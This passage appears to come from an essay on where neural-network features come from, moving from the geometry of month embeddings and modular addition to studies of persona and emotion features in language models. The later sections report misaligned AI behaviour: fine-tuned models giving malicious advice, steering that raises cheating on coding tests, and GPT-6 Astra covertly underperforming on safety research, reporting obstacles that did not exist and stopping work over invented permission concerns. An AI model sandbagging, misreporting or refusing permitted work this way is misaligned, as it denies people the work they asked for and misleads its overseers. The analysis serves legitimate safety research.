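In the limit, the circle accounts for about 54% of the variance among the embeddings, and the waves with two cycles account for 17%. These waves bend the circle up and down twice, producing a saddle shape that researchers compare to a Pringle.

### Testing the prediction on text

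Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They estimated s from the co-occurrence of the months rather than fitting it to the embeddings. The embeddings formed the predicted circle, and the relative sizes of the components were about right, although the theory did not predict their absolute scale. The researchers left May out when they determined the axes because "may" is also a common verb, which pulls its embedding off the circle.

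In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) later measured the agreement more precisely on a smaller sample of Wikipedia. They replaced each entry for a pair of months with the average over all pairs the same number of months apart. These averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original entries, so the symmetry is approximate. On the main circle, the median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees, close to the predicted 30. On the circle for two cycles a year, it was 66 degrees, compared with a predicted 60. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months' names.

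These numbers indicate whether Wikipedia is symmetric enough to produce a circle. At least in the study by Karkada and colleagues, they don't show whether training finds the circle, because the researchers calculated the embeddings directly from the matrix instead of running word2vec. The evidence on that question comes from the 2025 comparison with real word2vec.

The theory also predicts different shapes for different data, which a general account of models learning concepts does not. Historical years do not wrap around, so they should form an open curve, and the years from 1700 to 2020 do so in the Wikipedia embeddings. The curve has small kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of articles about them. In Bach's chorales, Storan and colleagues found that moving all the chords up or down by the same amount, or inverting them so that major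 chords become minor, changes their co-occurrence little. Given this symmetry, their theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, and the embeddings matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

For word embeddings, this supports a strong ingredient claim. One can change the entries of the co-occurrence matrix, hold everything else fixed and calculate the resulting embeddings, which is the comparison a causal claim requires. If co-occurrence across the whole vocabulary stopped linking the end of the year to its beginning, the circle of months would open into a curve, like the one for historical years. One couldn't predict this change just from finding that a finished model's features match human concepts.

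### Removing the co-occurrence of months

The obvious way to test the theory is to remove the statistic it relies on. Karkada and colleagues set the entry for each pair of months to zero, as if the months occurred independently, and recalculated the embeddings. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they did not delete any sentences or retrain a model. Deleting the sentences would have changed more, since a sentence that mentions December, January and skiing also links each month to skiing.

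With 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The inner products of their embeddings even came close to the entries the researchers had erased.

This happens because the use of many other words also varies with the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Two months with similar relations to hundreds of such words get similar embeddings even if they never occur together. If each embedding had as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, the embeddings could reproduce these zero counts exactly and the circle would disappear. With only 1,000 numbers each, they keep the large patterns, including the seasonal one.

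The size of a pattern depends on how many words share it. For words spread evenly around the year, the eigenvalue of the yearly wave is proportional to the number of words. If 1,200 words followed the seasons as regularly as the 12 months do, the months' own block of the matrix would have an eigenvalue only 1% as large as the whole group's, so erasing that block would hardly change the wave.

Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation by calculating embeddings from much smaller matrices, again leaving out the co-occurrences between months. The circle reappeared when they used the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when they used the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen", because numbers aren't seasonal. Adding more seasonal words made the reconstruction more accurate.

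The failed deletion therefore refutes only the claim that the circle depends on direct co-occurrence between months. The circle could still originate in the data, because the remaining data contained a substitute, as it did for the chess models that learned to respond to checks from positions that contained none. Here, though, the theory identifies the substitute in advance and predicts that a larger deletion, removing the seasonal pattern from all words, including "ski" and "beach", should destroy the circle.

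Deleting actual sentences has given similar results. Karkada and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and others, who removed every sentence that contained a pair of words from an analogy, such as "king" and "queen". Embeddings trained on the remaining text could still complete the analogies.

### Circles without co-occurrence

Networks can also develop circles that no pairwise statistic explains. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, so on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and others reverse-engineered small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned this task. The networks placed the numbers around circles and added them by rotation. Researchers call the sine and cosine waves that describe these circles Fourier features.

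In a complete table of such sums, every number occurs equally often with every other, whether both are inputs or one is the answer. The matrix M is therefore zero everywhere, and word2vec would learn nothing from the table. The circles must come from the task of giving the right answer.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived a network's features from its training objective. The margin on a single example is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of a wrong one, and a network's margin is its smallest margin on any example. Scaling up all the weights increases the margin without changing any answer, so margins should be compared only between networks whose weights have the same total size.

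Their network has one hidden layer. For inputs a and b, each unit computes (uₐ + v_b)² and multiplies the result by a weight w_c for every possible answer c. Any list of weights is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Write û(j), v̂(j) and ŵ(j) for the strength of frequency j in the three lists. Averaged over all sums and all wrong answers, the unit's contribution to the margin is proportional to

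Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j).

The minus sign concerns only the direction of the wave. The three strengths at each frequency are multiplied together, so the total across frequencies is larger when a unit concentrates on one frequency. Suppose the squares of all its strengths must add up to 1. If the unit uses a single frequency, each of the three strengths is 1/√3 and their product is 0.19. If it splits its weights equally between two, each strength is 1/√6, each product is 0.07 and the total is 0.14.

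Morwani and colleagues proved that if p is a prime number above 2 and the network has at least 4(p − 1) units, every network with the largest possible margin has one frequency per unit and uses all the frequencies. They also constructed a network that gets every sum right without such units, but its margin is smaller. The Fourier features therefore follow from maximizing the margin, not from accuracy alone.

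With a very small penalty on the weights, the network with the lowest loss also has the largest margin, but the theorem does not prove that gradient descent will find that network. In experiments, gradient descent came close. When the network had the squared units and the unusual penalty that the proof assumes, almost all the strength of each unit's input weights was in one frequency. With more common units and an ordinary penalty, the share was around 90%.

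*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extended the theorem to sums of more than two numbers. The required width grows quickly, reaching 2,944 units for four numbers and p = 47.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the features from the training process itself, using the standard loss and following the frequencies within each unit. In each unit, the frequency that starts out strongest and with its input and output waves best aligned grows faster than the rest. In a network with 512 units and p = 23, every unit ended up with a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies. As with induction heads, the features in general and the feature of a particular unit need different explanations. The task explains why the features are waves, and the random initial weights determine which wave each unit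 gets.

The order of learning can also depend on the data. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), each number enters the network as a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the network will learn the frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest.

These derivations also have limits. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a network with only one unit need not produce a single frequency. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a wide network, but it shows that the theorem's conclusion depends on width.

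The objective also can't be cleanly separated from the data. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) express the main forces in training as statistics of the table of sums, conditional on some of its numbers. Those statistics are cyclic shifts, so their natural components are waves, for the same reason as with the months. The table has a symmetry that pair frequencies don't capture, and a network learns it only if its objective rewards using both inputs together.

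### From word embeddings to language models

The proof about months covers word embeddings, but language models have many layers, predict the next token and represent a word differently in each context. To extend their explanation to language models, Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with activity in Gemma 2 2B. They recorded the activity at the last token of prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months again formed a circle, and the plots look much like the predicted ones.

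This is another match in a finished model, with the same weaknesses as any other. Gemma's circle is also not very specific evidence for co-occurrence, because symmetry means that any statistic that treats all months alike would produce waves, whether it involves pairs of words, whole passages or questions such as which month comes five months after November. Engels and others found evidence that language models use their circles to answer such questions, and modular addition shows that the questions could produce a circle without co-occurrence. The sizes of the components are more informative than the circle, because they depend on how quickly the particular statistic declines.

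Some details of Gemma's representations do not come from co-occurrence. Years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar representations because Gemma reads each digit as a separate token. For the American states, the largest component separated one-token names from two-token names, and the researchers left it out of their comparison. The representation of the month of May also depends on context. May stays off the circle in every layer when the prompt is the word alone, but in a sentence about months it moves toward its proper place from layer to layer, which a fixed embedding cannot do. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain this.

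Similar comparisons exist for other concepts. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) predicted how concepts divide into broader and narrower categories. Gemma's output weights fitted this prediction much better than a shuffled baseline did. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activity of seven language models for the names of stars and other celestial objects, and in five models they found the components that their theory predicts for points on a sphere. Matches to several different shapes are harder to dismiss than a match to one circle, but all of these results come from trained models.

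Most proofs about how transformers learn features assume artificial text, simplified architectures or unusual training procedures. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analysed standard training on natural text, but their formulas cover only its early stage. Their models have attention but lack the other standard type of layer. With weights near zero, such a model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of 1/V. The first updates correct the difference between this guess and the text. After t steps with learning rate η, the output weights are approximately tηB, where

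Bᵢⱼ = P(i) [P(j | i) − 1/V]

and P(j | i) is the probability that token j comes right after token i. The weights that carry information between positions grow roughly as (tη)²/2, and those that determine where a head attends as (tη)⁴/8. If tη is 0.05, these factors are 0.05, 0.00125 and less than 0.000001. A model therefore learns which tokens follow each other before it learns where to attend. The approximation is guaranteed only while tη is small, although Im and colleagues found that it remained close for longer in practice.

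In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how long such a simple description stays accurate during the training of three Pythia models. For the 1,000 most common tokens, they replaced the output of every attention head with a prediction based on its average behaviour, which ignores word order. Up to about step 100, this left the loss almost unchanged, even though the models had already learned a great deal. The replacement began to increase the loss around step 128, and the increase grew sharply while induction heads were forming. A theory based on averages may therefore be nearly complete for a model very early in training and increasingly incomplete after that.

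They also tested co-occurrence directly in finished models by using it to predict how the average representation of each token changes from layer to layer. They scored the predictions by their cosine similarity with the actual averages.

| Prediction based on | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| The token alone | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Co-occurrence in text | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| The model's average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 |

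Adler and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence reproduces much of the effect of average attention. But most of its score can be obtained without any context, and it closes only about a third of the remaining gap in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma. Co-occurrence is therefore a poor substitute for what the later layers do. This doesn't count directly against the explanation of the months, because the embeddings that enter the first layer may already contain the circle.

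Retraining could settle whether the circle of months in a language model comes from the statistics of the text or from the task of calculating with dates. One model would learn from text with the month names randomly swapped, except in calendar calculations that use every month and every interval equally often. These calculations have the flat pair frequencies of modular addition, so a circle in this model would have to come from the task. A second model would learn from ordinary text without the calculations. If only the second model developed the circle, the explanation that Karkada and colleagues proved for word embeddings would have passed a causal test in a language model.

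## Claims about where persona and emotion features in language models come from

Retraining a large language model to find out where a feature came from is expensive, so AI companies mostly draw conclusions about training from the models they already have. Several recent arguments are about features for character types, such as villains, and for emotions, such as desperation. These features matter for safety because adding one to a chatbot can make it cheat or give harmful advice.

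The arguments are mostly about the stage of training at which a feature arose. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers can also fine-tune a finished assistant on a small data set of their own.

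### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Emergent misalignment is this kind of broad misbehaviour, which narrow fine-tuning on bad examples causes.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning a model on bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers with the help of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. After fine-tuning on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

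The researchers looked for the features behind the change using an SAE with 2.1 million entries, trained on the base model's activity. They put 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the entries by how much their average activity rose. They then steered the model with 1,000 of the top entries and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The entry with the strongest effect was especially active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

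### What the persona experiments establish

Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. The researchers limited the strength of steering so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. Within the usual limits of steering, this is good evidence that the feature can control the behaviour. But higher activity does not always bring misalignment. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests but scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

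The comparison of correct and incorrect answers is a training intervention, because the models started from the same weights and learned from different answers. The change in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad data. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. These results support a claim about one ingredient of training, that bad answers raised the feature's activity.

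Raising a feature's activity is different from creating the feature. The SAE's dictionary came from the base model and stayed fixed, so the researchers could describe fine-tuning only in terms of features that already existed. If fine-tuning had created a new direction, the SAE would have missed it or split it among existing features. The researchers chose this method because they expected the important features to form in pre-training, so the method cannot test that expectation.

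The paper is more cautious about the feature's origin than it is elsewhere. The researchers write that a model "may learn a variety of personas" in pre-training, including misaligned ones. The toxic persona feature seems to predate the fine-tuning, since the SAE found it in the base model. A network with random weights would also be unlikely to respond alike to so many different quotations from unpleasant characters. Pre-training therefore probably produced the feature, but the evidence doesn't show which text was responsible. The quotations that activate the feature now may not be what produced it, and they came from a public collection of web pages rather than the SAE's training text. Novels, forum arguments and crime reports could each have been enough, and nobody tested this by removing any of them and retraining GPT-4o.

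Wang and colleagues also propose that fine-tuning amplifies a persona because it is useful for lowering the loss. On their account, a persona that tends to give bad advice makes the bad answers in the data more probable, but it also brings other habits that make the model misaligned in general. One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, although most of the data trained the model to make errors. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors, so that feature is more likely to have lowered the loss. A more direct test would add each feature to the original model and measure the loss on the bad answers, then block the feature during fine-tuning and check whether the misbehaviour still spreads.

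The experiments are more conclusive about safety training, because the researchers had a version of GPT-4o that had not learned to refuse harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers made this version about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so safety training is not necessary for the effect and does little to prevent it. Reinforcement learning on another model, o3-mini, made the version without safety training considerably more misaligned than the version with it. The effect of safety training thus depends on the kind of training that follows.

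Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and the fine-tuning was short. Longer training might change a model's features so much that an SAE from the base model would no longer describe them well.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, present a general theory that would cover emergent misalignment as one example. They credit the basic idea to many earlier writers. According to the theory, a language model learns in pre-training to simulate the many characters in its training text, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

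In its strictest form, the theory treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule. If a training example pairs the request x with the answer y, then

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character).

Characters who would probably have given that answer become more likely. In the invented example below, the answer contains insecure code that the user did not ask for.

| Character | Probability before | Probability of such an answer | After one example | After two examples |
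|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Careless | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.83 |

A malicious character would also give harmful advice about money, so the misbehaviour spreads. But if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, all three characters might comply with a probability of about 0.9, and the example would barely change the odds between them. Researchers have tested this by adding such requests to the training prompts without changing the answers, a method called inoculation prompting. The resulting models did not become broadly misaligned.

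This is strong support for part of the theory, because the experiments changed the training data and the theory predicts the result. But they tested how fine-tuning generalises, and they measured behaviour. The result would be the same whatever text had given the model its idea of a malicious programmer. The same applies to an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

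Marks and colleagues rely partly on matches between features and human concepts to support the claim that the Assistant draws on characters from pre-training. Some features are active on pre-training text in which people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic, and adding those features makes the Assistant behave the same way. This shows that the model uses the same features for people and for the Assistant, but not when it began using them for either.

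Comparing models before and after post-training gives better evidence of when features formed. SAEs trained on a base model usually also work well on the assistant made from it. Lu and colleagues found a direction, the "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant at one end and helpful, professional human characters nearby. The same axis exists in the base models, where it seems to represent people of that kind, so post-training cannot have created it. It is less clear which pre-training text produced the axis. Pre-training data now includes writing about earlier chatbots, and Marks and colleagues note that this appears to influence how current assistants behave. The axis in a recent base model could therefore result partly from the post-training of older models.

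Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, which they call persona vectors. Both prompts and fine-tuning data can shift a model along these directions, which suggests that fine-tuning often draws on traits that a prompt could also elicit. When Anthropic announced the work, it still described the source of models' character traits as "poorly understood".

Marks and colleagues caution that their own evidence may be biased, because features from pre-training could be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers will mostly find inherited features because those are the ones their tools can detect. Some features appear only after post-training, although Minder and colleagues put their share below 1% in the models they compared. These features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions.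 It is unclear whether they extend an existing character or the model learned them from scratch.

### Rival accounts of the same behaviour

Rivals to the theory differ on how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature in horror fiction, is that the network has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant. The "operating system" view is that the network is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. An intermediate "router" view is that post-training may add a simple mechanism for switching between characters, and that this mechanism can serve an aim none of the characters has.

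Marks and colleagues illustrate the last possibility with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If a developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, the model might learn a version of Alice who lies. It might instead switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is lying. The two models would give the same answers, and both would have features for Alice and Bob from pre-training, but they would differ in what post-training added.

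Another experiment shows that a clear result can fit several rival explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, received an unfinished user message about a coin flip. Heads meant the model would solve a dice problem, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the message, the base model typically gave heads and tails about even odds.

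Post-training evidently caused the difference, since it is all that separates the finished model from its base. Yet supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network acquired preferences of its own, while supporters of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits leaked into text by other speakers. Marks and colleagues think their observations do little to favor either view.

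They expect models to reuse characters from pre-training mainly because doing so is a simple way to do well in post-training, which rewards the kind of answers a helpful person would give. This argument is about what training tends to favour, so exceptions are possible. Networks that started with random weights have learned to play chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to imitate. Longer post-training may therefore give models more opportunity to develop goal-directed behaviour that does not come from a character.

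### Emotion features

*The Persona Selection Model* cites emotional language as one sign that chatbots draw on human characters. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the features involved in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The vector for an emotion is the model's average activity on stories about that emotion minus the average over all emotions. They also removed directions that accounted for much of the variation in the model's activity on emotionally neutral text.

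The vectors match human concepts well. Their main axis of variation correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of how intense they are. The researchers are not surprised by this and expect that a simple embedding of the emotion words might show a similar structure. This structure could arise from the statistics of the words, as with the circle of months.

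Other tests show that the vectors respond to more than single words. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol than when the user reported 1,000 in an otherwise identical message. Steering also had large effects. On seven programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly, it cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it.

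Sofroniew and colleagues conclude from such results that emotion representations are "not merely an incidental by-product of language modeling" but help to determine behaviour. The claim about behaviour is well supported. But if "by-product" refers to how the representations arose, steering a finished model cannot rule out that they are one, because a by-product can still have effects, as the spandrels of St Mark's illustrate. Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest that emotion features help a model predict text, since a desperate character acts differently from a calm one. This claim about usefulness is plausible, but steering a finished model does not test it either.

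There is better evidence that the features come from pre-training at all. The researchers measured the activity of the same vectors in the base model and the post-trained model, just before each began its reply. The activity in the two models correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. If post-training had created the features, the base model would be unlikely to show such a similar pattern.

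This comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the directions had changed. They derived the vectors from the finished model, so a feature that rotated during post-training would look weaker in the base model than it was. Deriving a second set of vectors from the base model would show how much the directions had moved.

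Post-training made Claude's vectors for brooding, reflective and gloomy moods more active, and those for playful, exuberant and spiteful moods less active. The shifts were similar on neutral and difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the training discouraged both flattery and hostility. But the comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it cannot show which examples or rewards caused these shifts.

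Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, makes the causal claim more directly. It states that the way developers train models "pushes them to act like a character with human-like characteristics", and that it may then be natural for models to develop machinery resembling emotions. The measurements are compatible with this, but none of them comes from a model trained differently.

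### Retraining with more or less text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the pre-training text to test whether text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave worse. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips.

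The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For a second model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about sinister non-human beings such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the web text, and the researchers replaced it with more samples from the remaining text. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

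The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The scenarios came from articles and textbooks on AI safety, but the researchers had written the artificial documents to resemble only the scenarios from articles. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pre-training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
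|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to the textbook scenarios. This directly supports an ingredient claim about behaviour. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the third model's 51% may reflect random choice rather than a tendency to choose misaligned actions, and its textbook score did not change. The filter made a clear difference, but it removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as negative discussion, so the result does not isolate the effect of negative portrayals.

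Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different seeds, so their error bars show variation between eight ways of wording the questions, not between training runs. A different seed could explain a rise from 45% to 51%, but is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%. None of the four models was trained on the same quantity of artificial documents about another subject, such as people making honest decisions, so part of the benefit might not depend on the documents being about AI.

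The differences partly survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Marks and colleagues cite the study as evidence that descriptions of malign AI in pre-training make the finished assistant more malign. That happened in some versions where the researchers added the documents late, but not in the main experiment.

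Timing mattered less for documents about aligned AI. Adding them only in the last 1% of base training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many artificial documents. So the model could acquire most of the aligned disposition very late, presumably by drawing on concepts it had already learned.

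Tice and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their study does not show whether the added documents created a new feature, strengthened an old one or linked the word "AI" to a different character. They released their models so that others could examine the internal features. Drawing on the persona research, others could look for features that respond to trustworthy or villainous characters and compare how active those features are in the four models.

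The researchers also tested whether good examples in pre-training would protect a model against emergent misalignment, but they did not. The persona explanation could still be right, because the model had also read about many human villains. A more relevant experiment would remove hostile and sarcastic characters from the pre-training text, check whether the toxic persona feature still forms, and then fine-tune the model on bad advice. If the feature still formed, the model might have learned it from other text.

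### A behaviour that grew during reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a change that the company observed while training a model but could not explain. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist when they used it for safety research. thezvi quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

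They tested this with pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, presenting the work either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Because the researchers changed only the presentation, they could conclude that it caused Astra to complete fewer items in the safety version.

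The explanation for the gap is less certain. The reasoning Astra writes before it answers sometimes included ethical doubts about the task. When the researchers excluded open refusals, the gap fell from 6 percentage points to 5, and when they also excluded cases where the reasoning included a decision to withhold help, it fell to 4.7. It fell to 0.75 only when they excluded every case with even a brief ethical doubt.

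The association is strong, but the doubts may not have caused the poor work. Something in the network may classify a task as dangerous and separately produce both the written doubt and the reduced effort. In that case, training Astra not to express doubts would hide the warning sign without increasing its effort. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which is better evidence that caution plays a part. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, and found no sign in the written reasoning of a plan to obstruct safety research. Several people whom thezvi quotes suggest that the effects of training Astra to refuse dangerous requests had spread to research that only resembles them.

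OpenAI also tracked the gap through training. IT之家 reports that it was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points. This shows when the behaviour emerged, but reinforcement learning combines many tasks, graders and updates, any of which might be responsible. The cause could even be earlier, if supervised fine-tuning left a tendency toward caution that affected Astra's work only after reinforcement learning strengthened it. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol does little to narrow down the cause, because OpenAI's safety overview of Astra describes changes to everything from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

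The investigation found two possible causes. One was a grader that, in certain tests, gave higher scores for quietly doing less than for either refusing openly or completing the task. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so training with this grader could have led Astra to underperform, but OpenAI could not establish that it had.

The other possible cause was a data set from supervised fine-tuning. Training on it made a model more likely to invent missing permissions and to stop work for safety reasons, but further experiments did not show that the data set alone could explain Astra's behaviour. When the researchers then subtracted the weight changes produced by the data set from the finished Astra, the gap disappeared and Astra completed more of the safety tasks.

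Subtracting weights from a finished model resembles ablation more than retraining, so the result doesn't establish that the data set was the cause. Later updates were made with those weight changes already present, and a run without the data set might have reached the same behaviour by another route. The subtraction may also have removed a general caution that many parts of the training had built up. Both results would make sense if the data set mattered only in combination with the grader.

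Researchers could test this by training from the same checkpoint with both the data set and the grader, with neither, and with each alone, repeating each run with several seeds. If the gap grew only when both were present, neither alone would be the cause, and correcting either one would prevent the growth.
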